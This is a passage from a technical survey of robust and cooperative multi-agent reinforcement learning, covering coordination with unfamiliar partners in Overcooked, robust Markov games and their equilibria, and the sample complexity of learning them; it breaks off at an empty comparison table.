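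$$J_1(\pi_1^*, \pi_2) \ge J_1(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*) \quad \text{for every } \pi_2$$

Cooperative games offer no such protection. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difference with two small game trees. In the competitive one, the agent plans for a payoff of 3 and gets 7 when its opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative one, it plans for 8 and gets 1 when its teammate makes a mistake.

Lauffer and colleagues observe that self-play in a zero-sum game rewards an agent for exposing its opponent's flaws, which the opponent then learns to fix. In a cooperative game, an agent that exposed its teammate's flaws would lower its own reward, so it learns to avoid triggering them, and they remain in the finished policy.

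To test their idea, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They trained two models to imitate human play, each on a separate half of the data, and used one as a stand-in for a human partner. Self-play agents did very well when paired with themselves but much worse with the stand-in, struggling to match even an agent that only imitated people. Some loss was unavoidable because the stand-in was a weaker player. But an agent trained with the stand-in did far better with it, so the partner's lack of skill explained only part of the drop.

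The result was weaker with real people. Sixty participants each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. Agents trained with the other human model earned more than self-play agents in three kitchens and about as much as the best self-play agents in the other two. The overall difference from plain self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01). However, Carroll and colleagues had excluded some games, many of them because the participant had made no attempt to cooperate. With those games included, the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

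Carroll and colleagues suspect that people narrowed the gap by adapting. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually moved in only one direction and kept colliding with their human partner until the human gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, the agents used only the top one and waited for the human to deliver soup from it while the human was filling the other.

### Why centralised training is no cure

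A centralised critic helps with the moving dynamics, because it receives everyone's actions, but its estimates still describe only one team. For a joint policy π, it estimates

$$Q^\pi(s, a) = r(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a) \; \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[ Q^\pi(s', a') \big]$$

The current joint action $a$ can be anything, but all later actions $a'$ come from the team's own policies. The estimate therefore covers a teammate that departs from its usual policy once and then returns to it, but not one that follows a different policy throughout.

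Suppose the first robot learned to go at the door and its partner learned to wait. If both go once, neither moves, and the critic's estimate is based on the partner waiting at the next step. With γ = 0.9, the critic estimates the collision's value for the first robot as 0.9 × 10 = 9. With a new partner that always goes, the true value is 0.

Value factorisation has the same limitation. The training target in QMIX uses the highest team value in the next state, which is the value when every agent picks its best action. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that networks trained this way mispredict the team's reward when some agents choose other actions. As the team improves, it rarely tries joint actions outside its routine, which leaves the network little data to correct these errors.

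A perfect critic would not solve the problem either. In the lever game, it would assign the correct value to all hundred joint actions, and the team would still pick at random among the nine tied for best. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) reports training teams with three centralised methods (VDN, QMIX and MAPPO) and two independent ones. Teams from different runs of the same algorithm learned incompatible conventions, and most teams scored significantly better in self-play than in cross-play.

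### Unfamiliar states or conflicting conventions

A low cross-play score can mean that two agents have conflicting conventions, or only that one agent is in a state it has never seen, perhaps because its new partner took a different route or put a plate on an unusual counter. Broader experience can make such states familiar, but it will not let an agent predict which of nine identical levers a stranger will pull.

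Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, separate the two with a small guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button has its own two bulbs, and lights the odd-numbered one for one animal and the even-numbered one for the other. Bob sees which bulb is lit and guesses the animal. Any button gives Bob the answer, so the players don't need to agree on a convention. Yet when the researchers trained ten pairs in self-play, the agents failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned only the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with all of the Alices.

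If a single policy can do well with all the partners, a failure may be due only to lack of experience. The partners' conventions conflict when the same observations call for different actions with different partners.

In the original Overcooked kitchens, Gessler and colleagues let ten agents play in every pairing and saved every tenth state. Each agent then continued in self-play from randomly chosen saved states. The researchers repeated this ten times during training. Each agent thus practised in situations that arise when agents from different runs play together, without ever training with an agent from another run.

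| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Self-play, varied starts | Cross-play, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In Forced Coordination, the gap nearly disappeared. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked failures are largely due to unfamiliar states, and that the original game is unsuitable as a test of coordination with strangers. The other two kitchens with large gaps support a weaker conclusion, because a substantial part of the loss remained. The proportional loss fell from 55% to 26% in Coordination Ring and from 64% to 24% in Counter Circuit. The method may also slightly overstate how well the agents coordinate with new partners. All ten agents trained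 from the same pool of states, which could have led them to similar habits, and their future test partners had helped to create that pool.

Carroll and colleagues had already considered this explanation in 2019 and thought it unlikely. Part of their evidence came from a planning program that recomputed a near-optimal joint plan after every move. The program could plan from any position, so no state was unfamiliar to it. It still did much worse with the human stand-in than with itself, apparently because its plans assumed that its partner would move as efficiently as it did. This is good evidence that wrong assumptions about a partner can hurt performance on their own, though the planner was fast enough for only two kitchens.

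Carroll and colleagues also proposed training one agent on many layouts. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) did something close to this, using a generator that rearranges and rotates the kitchens, and reports better coordination with new partners. The result does not settle the dispute, because varied kitchens both give the agent more states to learn from and make it harder for the agent to rely on a habit that suits only one layout.

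Conflicting conventions are clearest when one agent knows something the other needs. Gessler and colleagues designed new kitchens in which only one cook can see which recipe to make, and wrong deliveries lose points. Self-play pairs invented codes, such as placing a certain ingredient on the middle counter. In the simplest of these kitchens, they scored 154 with their own partners and −55 with others. Training from varied starts changed these scores to 156 and −17, but it did not help in a larger version, where the scores with other partners were −12 without it and −16 with it. These kitchens also have a button that reveals the recipe for a small penalty. Like the odd lever, the button is a slightly worse choice that strangers could both understand, and self-play pairs gain nothing by using it.

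Both explanations apply in some kitchens. In one, a cook can infer the recipe from the ingredients its partner puts in the pot. Training from varied starts raised the cross-play score there from 36 to 112, still well below the 170 those agents scored in self-play.

A small gap between seeds does not prove robustness either. Cramped Room shows almost no gap in the table above. But when Lauffer and colleagues searched for a sensible partner that a self-play agent would play badly with there, they found one that reduced its score from 240 to 4.6. The agent had learned that cooks pass each other clockwise, and the new partner went the other way. Agents from different seeds probably never exposed this weakness because they had all learned to circle in the same direction.

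## Worst-case games over uncertain environments

Agents that keep their training partners can still fail when the environment changes. A common defence is to plan for the worst environment in an uncertainty set. Researchers first developed this approach for a single agent, and the multi-agent version builds on that work.

### One agent and the worst environment

In a robust Markov decision process, one agent knows the rewards but not the exact transition probabilities. For each state $s$ and action $a$, the distribution over the next state can be any member of a set $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$. The agent looks for the policy with the highest return under the worst distributions in these sets. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) motivate this approach in *Robust control of Markov decision processes with uncertain transition matrices* by noting that the best policy can be very sensitive to transition probabilities,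 which are often estimated inaccurately.

Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, proved that the main results of ordinary planning carry over if the sets are rectangular. In the simplest form of rectangularity, the worst distribution for one state and action doesn't restrict the choice for any other. The worst-case value of a state then depends only on the worst-case values of the states that can follow it:

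$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{U}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s') V(s') \Big]$$

This is the robust Bellman equation, and the minimum inside it is the robust backup. The ordinary Bellman equation uses the nominal expected value instead of this minimum. A planner can solve the robust version one small minimisation at a time.

Rectangularity makes planning tractable, but it can combine conditions that never occur together. Suppose a robot must cross a floor that slopes in an unknown direction, then come back. A downhill crossing succeeds with probability 0.9 and an uphill one with probability 0.5. One crossing is always uphill and the other downhill, so the robot completes both with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. A rectangular set allows both crossings to be uphill, which lowers the worst-case probability to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

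Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, raise this objection and warn that the assumption can lead to highly conservative solutions. Dropping it altogether allows general uncertainty sets, which make planning intractable. As a compromise, they study a factor model in which shared factors (such as the slope of the floor) link the transition probabilities of different states.

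### Three kinds of uncertainty set

Let $p^0$ be the nominal distribution over next states for some state and action. Three kinds of set around it are common:

$$\text{Total variation:} \quad \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{s'} |p(s') - p^0(s')| \le \sigma$$

$$\text{Kullback-Leibler:} \quad \sum_{s'} p(s') \log \frac{p(s')}{p^0(s')} \le \sigma$$

$$\text{Contamination:} \quad p = (1-\theta)\, p^0 + \theta q \quad \text{for any distribution } q$$

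A total-variation radius σ limits how much probability can move from some next states to others. Under contamination, the next state follows the nominal distribution with probability 1 − θ and an arbitrary distribution with probability θ.

Suppose three next states have values 1, 0.5 and 0 and nominal probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The nominal expected value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65. With a total-variation radius of 0.2, the most harmful change moves 0.2 of probability from the best state to the worst. The probabilities become 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the robust backup is 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.45.

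| Uncertainty set | Worst probabilities | Robust backup |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal distribution only | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Total variation, σ = 0.2 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Contamination, θ = 0.2 | 0.40, 0.24, 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Kullback-Leibler, σ = 0.124 | 0.29, 0.32, 0.39 | 0.45 |

If the radius were larger than the probability of the best state, the remaining probability would come from the second-best state. With σ = 0.6, the probabilities become 0, 0.2 and 0.8, and the backup falls to 0.1.

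The same number has different effects depending on the uncertainty set. Contamination at level 0.2 does less damage here than a total-variation radius of 0.2, because some of the contaminated probability was already on the worst state.

The sets also differ in which transitions they allow. A Kullback-Leibler set never gives probability to a next state that is impossible in the nominal model, since the distance would be infinite. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) points out that a total-variation set can include such transitions. If a simulated robot never tips over, only training against the total-variation set can prepare it for tipping over, but that set may also include sudden jumps to states the robot could never reach in one step.

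These minimisations require little computation. In an earlier paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2003), Nilim and El Ghaoui report that planning with Kullback-Leibler bounds has the same worst-case complexity as ordinary planning.

Choosing the radius is harder, and there is no agreed rule. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* offers a statistical method that uses past observations to build a region containing the true parameters with a chosen probability, such as 95%, and then optimises for the worst case in that region. This covers estimation error but not the difference between a simulator and the real world, because more simulated data only shrinks the region around the simulator's parameters.

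A modest radius per step can also have a severe effect over an episode. At contamination level 0.2, the nominal dynamics hold for ten steps in a row with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so a plan that needs ten nominal steps will look very unlikely to succeed.

### One uncertainty set per agent

*Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2024) defines a version of the robust Markov game in which each agent $i$ has its own uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}_i$, of radius $\sigma_i$, around the shared nominal dynamics. A cautious agent can choose a larger radius than its partners.

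Shi and colleagues assume agent-wise rectangularity: each agent's set contains a separate ball of distributions for every state and every joint action. Under a joint policy π, the worst-case value for agent $i$ then satisfies

$$\underline{V}_i^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(s)} \Big[ r_i(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{U}_i(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s') \underline{V}_i^{\pi}(s') \Big]$$

The equation here is the discounted form, whereas Shi and colleagues use a fixed number of steps. It first takes the worst case for each joint action, then averages over the agents' joint actions. This order matters because the worst distribution depends on the joint action.

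Wang gives an example in which reversing the order changes the answer. The partner tosses a coin, and heads leads to a state with value 0 and tails to a state with value 1. The radius is 0.5. The robust backup is 0 after heads and 0.5 after tails, for an average of 0.25. Averaging first gives each state probability 0.5, and the robust backup of that distribution is 0. Some researchers define the uncertainty set around the averaged dynamics instead, which makes the set depend on the partners' policies and, in this example, makes the agent more pessimistic.

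### Robust equilibria

The equilibrium concepts from ordinary games carry over, with worst-case values in place of ordinary ones. In a robust Nash equilibrium, the agents act independently, and none can raise its own worst-case value by changing its policy alone:

$$\underline{V}_i^{(\pi_i', \pi_{-i})}(s) \le \underline{V}_i^{\pi}(s) \quad \text{for every agent } i, \text{ state } s \text{ and policy } \pi_i'$$

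Each side of the inequality is evaluated in its own worst environment. A deviation that increases an agent's return in one environment may therefore reduce its worst-case return, because the new policy may have a different worst environment.

A robust coarse correlated equilibrium satisfies the same inequality, but a mediator may coordinate the agents' actions. For a robust correlated equilibrium, let $\xi_i \diamond \pi$ be the joint policy after agent $i$ swaps its recommended actions by the rule $\xi_i$. The condition is

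$$\underline{V}_i^{\xi_i \diamond \pi}(s) \le \underline{V}_i^{\pi}(s) \quad \text{for every } i, s \text{ and } \xi_i$$

The three robust concepts are nested just as the ordinary ones are.

In *Discounted Robust Stochastic Games and an Application to Queueing Control*, Kardeş, Ordóñez and Hall (2011) proved that discounted games of this kind have equilibria. The players in their model don't know the true data of the game and don't need a probability distribution over the possible games. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2020) brought the model into multi-agent learning and developed a deep-learning method for it. They state the existence result for games with finitely many states and actions and compact uncertainty sets (bounded sets that include their boundaries).

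The usual argument first fixes the partners' policies, so that agent $i$ faces a single-agent robust problem, which has a best response. A fixed-point theorem then shows that there is a joint policy in which each agent's policy is a best response to the others'.

The existence of a robust equilibrium doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents will choose. The lever game ends after one move, so uncertainty about the next state doesn't affect it. Each of the nine levers with a reward of 1 still gives a robust equilibrium, and two agents trained in separate runs may pull different ones.

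A larger radius does not prepare an agent for such a partner either. Suppose an agent at the door has learned to go while its partner waits, so that it gets through with probability 1. If the new partner also goes, that probability is 0. The two next-state distributions are a total-variation distance of 1 apart, the largest possible, so the radius would have to be 1 to cover the new partner. But with a radius of 1, the worst case sends the agent to the worst next state whatever the agents do, so the backup gives no reason to prefer one action over another.

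A ball around the averaged dynamics covers small changes in a partner's behaviour. If the partner's action probabilities shift by at most 0.1 in total variation, the agent's next-state probabilities also shift by at most 0.1. But a different convention is rarely a small change. Zhang and colleagues treat robustness to changed opponent policies as a separate problem. Their motivating example is self-driving cars that don't know one another's rewards, but in the model's equilibrium each car still plans for the other cars' equilibrium policies.

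### Agents that plan for different worlds

Zhang and colleagues describe uncertainty as an extra player, nature, that plays against each agent. Because nature can treat each agent differently, Shi and colleagues describe a game with $n$ agents as one with $2n$ players.

In this example, two opponents face the three next states from before. The states' values are 1, 0.5 and 0 for the first agent and −1, −0.5 and 0 for the second. Both agents use a total-variation radius of 0.2.

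| | Probabilities | Value for first agent | Value for second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal environment | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.65 | −0.65 |
| First agent's worst case | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | **0.45** | −0.45 |
| Second agent's worst case | 0.7, 0.3, 0.0 | 0.85 | **−0.85** |

The first agent plans for the second row and the second agent for the third, but the two rows cannot both be true. Each agent still gets at least its worst-case value if the true distribution is in both sets and the opponent follows the equilibrium. However, these guaranteed values add up to −0.4, even though the agents' rewards sum to zero in any actual environment.

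In an ordinary two-player zero-sum game, the highest payoff the first player can guarantee itself equals the lowest payoff the second player can hold it to. Roch and Wang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward*, explain that this equality, a basic tool of game theory, can fail when each player has its own worst environment. Methods designed for zero-sum games then no longer apply directly.

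Teammates with the same reward and the same uncertainty set don't have this conflict, because the same environment is worst for all of them. If the radii of their uncertainty sets differ, they may again plan for different environments. Roch and Wang leave games with a fully shared worst case to future work.

### The fishing game

Shi and colleagues use a game between a fisher and a police officer to show how a tiny change in the environment can reverse an equilibrium. In every round, the fisher chooses legal or illegal fishing and the officer chooses whether to patrol. Illegal fishing is punished with probability $c$, whether or not the officer patrols. The game's state is the number of punishments so far, and the fisher loses their licence when it reaches 100.

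Legal fishing gives the fisher a reward of $-1$. Illegal fishing gives $-20$ if it leads to punishment and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is $-20c$. The two choices have the same average reward when $c = 0.05$. The officer gets 1 for staying in, whether or not the fishing is legal. Patrolling gives the officer 0 if the fishing is legal and an average of $3 - 2c$ if it is illegal, so the officer patrols exactly when the fisher breaks the law.

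In city A, $c$ is 0.049, and in city B it is 0.051. The robust version lets $c$ differ from its nominal value by up to 0.005.

| Fisher's average reward per round | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Legal fishing | −1 | −1 |
| Illegal fishing, nominal | −0.98 | −1.02 |
| Illegal fishing, worst case | −1.08 | −1.12 |

In the ordinary game, the fisher in city A breaks the law and loses the licence after about 2,000 rounds on average. The fisher in city B obeys the law and is never punished. In the robust game, the fisher in both cities obeys the law and the officer stays in.

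The example is less dramatic than it looks, because using city A's policy in city B lowers the fisher's reward by only 0.02 per round, and losing the licence doesn't affect later rewards. The fisher's reward also doesn't depend on the officer, so the reversal begins with one agent's choice between two nearly equal options. Shi and colleagues note that the example is not tailored to their own class of games, and that the result comes from uncertain rewards rather than uncertain transitions.

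The robust version still has a tipping point, but it moves to a nominal value of 0.045, where the worst case is exactly 0.05. Two cities with nominal values of 0.044 and 0.046 would have opposite robust equilibria but the same ordinary equilibria.

### Robustness as a penalty

Worst-case planning is often equivalent to ordinary planning with a penalty. For a total-variation set, the penalty is the radius times the gap between the best and worst next-state values, as long as the best state has at least as much probability as the radius. Here the penalty is 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.2, which reduces the nominal backup of 0.65 to 0.45. The penalty makes plans with widely varying outcomes less attractive.

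McMahan, Artiglio and Xie (2024), in *Roping in Uncertainty*, prove a general version for games. Suppose that only the rewards are uncertain and that agent $i$'s reward may differ from its nominal value by any function $R$ in a set $\mathcal{R}_i$. In a game with one move, its worst-case reward is

$$\min_{R \in \mathcal{R}_i} \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[r_i(a) + R(a)] = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[r_i(a)] - \Omega_i(\pi), \qquad \Omega_i(\pi) = \max_{R \in \mathcal{R}_i} \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[-R(a)]$$

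The term $\Omega_i$ is a regulariser, a penalty that depends on the policy. A joint policy is a robust Nash equilibrium exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium of the game with this penalty. In a Markov game, the same holds with a penalty at every step. For this result, McMahan and colleagues need only $s$-rectangularity, a weaker assumption under which the worst case is chosen separately for each state but may be linked across the actions in that state.

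Suppose a single agent has two actions with nominal rewards of 1 and 0.9, and the squared errors in these rewards sum to at most 0.25. The penalty is then $0.5\sqrt{\pi_1^2 + \pi_2^2}$, where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the probabilities of the actions. Always choosing the first action guarantees an average reward of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Choosing by a fair coin toss guarantees 0.95 − 0.354, or about 0.60, because the worst-case error is now split between the two actions.

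Algorithms for regularised games can therefore solve robust ones, and regularisation that engineers add for other reasons may also make policies more robust. McMahan and colleagues extend this result to the popular entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for randomising. The match is less convincing here because the equivalent uncertainty set changes with the agent's own policy, so it doesn't describe a fixed collection of possible environments.

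The published set for the entropy bonus also seems to contain a sign error. Its lower bound on the reward for an action is the nominal reward plus $\tau \log \pi_i(a_i)$, where τ is the weight of the bonus, so the worst case subtracts the entropy term instead of adding it. Reversing the sign fixes the algebra, but every reward in the set is then at least as high as the nominal one, so the set offers no protection against lower rewards.

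### Why robust equilibria are hard to compute

Linear programming solves ordinary two-player zero-sum games efficiently. When rewards are uncertain, however, McMahan and colleagues show that finding a robust Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard, even for a zero-sum game with one state, one time step and the simplest form of rectangularity. They prove this by encoding an arbitrary game in the uncertainty sets.

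The game of Chicken shows how this works. Subtracting 7 from every payoff makes all payoffs zero or negative without changing the equilibria. The nominal game pays both drivers 0 whatever they do, so it is zero-sum and their choices don't affect their nominal payoffs. For each outcome, each driver's uncertain reward ranges from the shifted Chicken payoff up to 0. The worst case is the shifted payoff, so the robust equilibria of this game are exactly the equilibria of Chicken. The same construction works for any two-player game, so an efficient method for finding equilibria in robust zero-sum games would also find them efficiently in every two-player game.

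The hardness comes from penalties that depend on the combination of both players' moves. McMahan and colleagues show how to compute a robust equilibrium in polynomial time, under some technical conditions, if each player's penalty splits into a part that depends only on its own policy and a part that depends only on its opponent's. Several common ball-shaped uncertainty sets for the rewards meet this requirement.

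Correlated equilibria also avoid the problem. With agent-wise rectangularity, a planner working backwards from the last step can compute a robust backup for every joint action. These backups form an ordinary payoff table for each state, so linear programming works here too, as Shi and colleagues note.

### Long-run average reward

Discounting gives little weight to the distant future, which suits a short task better than a warehouse or communication network that runs indefinitely. Roch and Wang instead study the average reward per step over an endless run:

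$$g_i^{\pi}(s) = \min_{T \in \mathcal{U}} \; \liminf_{n \to \infty} \; \frac{1}{n} \, \mathbb{E}_{\pi,T} \Big[ \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_{i,t} \,\Big|\, s_0 = s \Big]$$

Without discounting, a small change in the dynamics can determine which states the agents occupy in the long run. Suppose a robot occasionally gets stuck, earns nothing while stuck and frees itself with probability 0.1 at each step. An uncertainty set with total-variation radius 0.1 includes an environment in which the robot never gets free, so its long-run average reward there is 0, however well it performed before getting stuck.

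Such jumps can rule out an equilibrium. Roch and Wang construct a two-player zero-sum game with three states and two actions that has no stationary robust Nash equilibrium, one in which the policies stay the same over time. They prove that such an equilibrium exists if the agents can eventually get from any state to any other under every policy and every environment in the set. The stuck robot example meets this condition only if the radius is below 0.1. They also prove existence under a weaker condition on which states the agents can reach and a technical assumption.

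Under the stronger condition, robust equilibria for discounted rewards approach equilibria for the average reward as the discount factor approaches 1, so an engineer can solve a discounted game with a factor close enough to 1 instead. Roch and Wang also give two direct algorithms. One converges to a robust equilibrium, but it needs further assumptions about the game and must find a Nash equilibrium of a one-move game at every iteration. The other avoids both requirements, but it is only guaranteed to reach a point where small policy changes bring no improvement. That point may not be an equilibrium.

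## How much data a robust equilibrium takes

The worst-case plans described so far start from known nominal transition probabilities. In practice, agents usually estimate these from samples, and the probabilities can differ for every joint action. Ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions in a single state, so collecting the samples can be harder than solving the game.

Most of the theory assumes a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any time step, state and joint action. The learner can therefore sample any situation without reaching it through play. The game has $S$ states and lasts $H$ steps, agent $i$ has $A_i$ actions, and each step gives a known reward between 0 and 1. The goal is an ε-robust equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent can raise its worst-case return by more than ε by deviating alone.

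### Robust Nash value iteration

Shi and colleagues, who devised the fishing game, also proposed an algorithm for this setting, distributionally robust Nash value iteration (DR-NVI). It uses total-variation sets and works as follows:

1. For every time step, state and joint action, draw $N$ next states from the simulator. Their frequencies form the estimated row $\hat{p}$, the distribution over next states.
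2. Start at the last time step, after which all values are zero.
3. For every agent, state and joint action, add the reward to the robust backup of the next step's values.
4. Treat the results at each state as the payoff table of a one-move game and compute an equilibrium of it.
5. Take each agent's average payoff in that equilibrium as its value for the state, move one time step back and return to step 3.

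Despite the algorithm's name, step 4 can compute a Nash, correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium. Step 3 seems to require a search over every distribution in the uncertainty set, but it reduces to a search for one number, a cap α on the next-state values:

$$\max_{\alpha} \Big[ \sum_{s'} \hat{p}(s') \min\{V(s'), \alpha\} - \sigma \big(\alpha - \min_{s'} V(s')\big) \Big]$$

The three next states from the previous section have values 1, 0.5 and 0 and probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At a radius of 0.2, a cap of 1 gives 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45 and a cap of 0.5 gives 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so the backup is 0.45. At a radius of 0.6, the same caps give 0.05 and 0.1, so the lower cap is better.

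Let $D$ be the smaller of $H$ and $1/\min_i \sigma_i$. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, Shi and colleagues prove that DR-NVI succeeds with high probability if the total number of samples is at least

$$\frac{S H^3 D \prod_i A_i}{\varepsilon^2}$$

They also prove that no algorithm can succeed on every game if it works from a dataset of independent samples with fewer than about

$$\frac{S H^3 D \max_i A_i}{\varepsilon^2}$$

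The upper and lower bounds differ only in how they depend on the number of actions each agent has. The upper bound grows with the product of these counts, while the lower bound grows only with the largest count, so the two match when only one agent has more than one action.

The factor $D$ reflects how far apart an agent's values can be. Each robust backup shrinks the gap between the best and worst values at the next step to at most 1 − σ times its size. At a radius of 0.2, the gap never exceeds 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5, however long the game lasts. Values in a narrow range take fewer samples to estimate, so DR-NVI needs no more samples than the comparable method for ordinary games, and fewer once every agent's radius is well above $1/H$. This advantage depends on the type of uncertainty set. Wang notes that, for a single agent, sets based on the chi-squared divergence can make learning considerably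 harder.

Suppose ten agents have ten actions each, the horizon is 10, every radius is 0.2 and the accuracy ε is 0.1. Without constants and logarithmic factors, the upper bound is 5 × 10¹⁵ samples per state. A simulator that produced a million samples a second would need about 158 years for each state. The lower bound is 5 million samples, or five seconds. (The lower-bound theorem requires a horizon of at least 12, so this figure only indicates the scale.)

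Researchers call this exponential growth with the number of agents the curse of multiagency. It may be unavoidable for Nash equilibria, which can take exponentially many samples to learn even in ordinary games. Coarse correlated equilibria of ordinary games take far fewer. The Q-FTRL algorithm learns them from about $SH^4\sum_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ samples, or 100 million per state in this example. Attempts to avoid exponential growth in robust games have therefore concentrated on coarse correlated equilibria.

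### Why ordinary learning rules do not carry over

The algorithms that avoid the product in ordinary games never estimate a row for every joint action. Each agent keeps a probability for each of its own actions and raises the probabilities of actions that did well. In a typical round, the agent sees one sampled next state and scores its action by the reward plus the value of that state. Such a rule is called no-regret if, over many rounds, the agent does about as well on average as it would have with the best fixed action. When every agent follows a no-regret rule, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium.

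This relies on errors cancelling, because the value of one sampled state is a noisy estimate that matches the expected value only on average. The robust backup is nonlinear, so the errors no longer cancel. In Wang's coin example from the previous section, with a radius of 0.5, the average of the two robust backups is 1/4, but the robust backup of the averaged row is 0.

With the same numbers, no scoring rule based on one sampled state can be right on average for every joint action. Suppose the agent records a score $x$ when it sees the state worth 0 and $y$ when it sees the state worth 1. A joint action that always leads to the first state has a robust backup of 0, and one that always leads to the second has a robust backup of 1/2, so $x$ must be 0 and $y$ must be 1/2. A joint action that leads to either state with equal probability then gets an average score of 1/4, although its robust backup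 is 0, and averaging over more rounds does not remove this error.

### Contamination sets

One solution is to choose an uncertainty set for which the backup is linear. For contamination sets, the backup is

$$(1-\theta) \sum_{s'} p(s') V(s') + \theta \min_{s'} V(s')$$

With θ = 0.5, the coin example gives 1/4 whether the agent averages before or after the backup. One sampled state per update is again enough. *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiao and Li, 2024) extends Q-FTRL to these sets and obtains a sample-complexity bound that grows with the sum of the agents' action counts. The method also finds a robust Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

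However, contamination sets give little protection. The term θ min V is the same for every joint action, so it cannot make an agent prefer a safer one. For example, a next state that is certain to be worth 0.65 has the same average value as the earlier gamble between 1, 0.5 and 0. At θ = 0.2, contamination values both at 0.52, whereas a total-variation set of radius 0.2 values the certain state at 0.52 and the gamble at 0.45. Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction*, point out that contamination is equivalent to an ordinary problem with a particular discount factor, which in effect makes the agents more short-sighted.

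### Sets that depend on the partners' policies

Shi, Gai and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, still use total variation but centre each agent's uncertainty set on the nominal dynamics averaged over its partners' current policies. The coin example is therefore worth 0 by definition. An agent needs only one row for each of its own actions, and it can estimate that row by letting its partners follow their policies.

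Their algorithm, Robust-Q-FTRL, works backwards in time and repeats a learning round $K$ times at each time step. In each round, every agent samples $N$ next states for each state and each of its own actions, then uses the observed frequencies to compute a robust backup. The agent mixes this backup into a running estimate $Q_i$ and gives each action a new probability proportional to $\exp(\eta Q_i)$, where $\eta$ controls how strongly the policy favours the best action. Both $N$ and $K$ grow with $1/\varepsilon^2$, so the total number of samples grows with $1/\varepsilon^4$.

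Shi, Gai and colleagues defend these sets with experiments from behavioural economics, in which people judged the risk of their overall expected outcome rather than the risk of each joint action separately. This is a reason to use the sets when predicting human players, but a weaker reason to use them for robots, whose designers want protection from errors in the model of the environment. The sets also change whenever a partner learns, which makes them harder to check against real-world measurements.

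The equilibrium is also defined differently. A mediator draws a set of independent policies at random, and each agent averages its worst-case values over the draw. This definition matches the usual coarse correlated equilibrium in ordinary games, but may differ from it when backups are nonlinear. Shi, Gai and colleagues warn that their bound is not directly comparable with earlier ones.

### Batches of samples with unchanged sets

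Wang (November 2026) keeps the original total-variation sets, with a separate ball for every joint action, and replaces the single sampled state with a batch. The algorithm works backwards through the game and, at each state, repeats these steps:

1. Every agent draws an action from its own current probabilities.
2. The simulator returns $n$ next states for the resulting joint action.
3. Every agent computes the robust backup of the same batch, using its own values and radius.
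4. Every agent converts its payoff to a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weight of the action it played by $\exp(-\gamma \ell / (x + \gamma))$, where $x$ is the probability with which it chose that action.

Dividing by $x$ compensates for agents rarely trying some actions, and the small constant γ keeps the correction from becoming too large. After the last round, the mediator's rule is to pick one of the rounds at random and have the agents draw their actions from the probabilities they used in that round.

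The batch makes the bias small but doesn't remove it. The average estimate differs from the true backup by at most the gap between the best and worst values divided by $2\sqrt{n}$, regardless of the number of states. For the coin-toss joint action, whose true backup is 0, the average estimate is 0.25 with one sample, 0.125 with two and about 0.02 with a hundred. The agents never need an accurate estimate of every row, so the amount of data needed no longer depends on the product of the action counts. But it again grows with $1/\varepsilon^4$, because the number of rounds and the batch size both grow with $1/\varepsilon^2$.

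The table compares the bounds, where $A_*$ is the largest action count. The last two columns give samples per state when each agent has ten actions, $H$ = 10, $D$ = 5 and ε = 0.1. They leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Result | Uncertainty set | Equilibrium | Sample bound | Five agents | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
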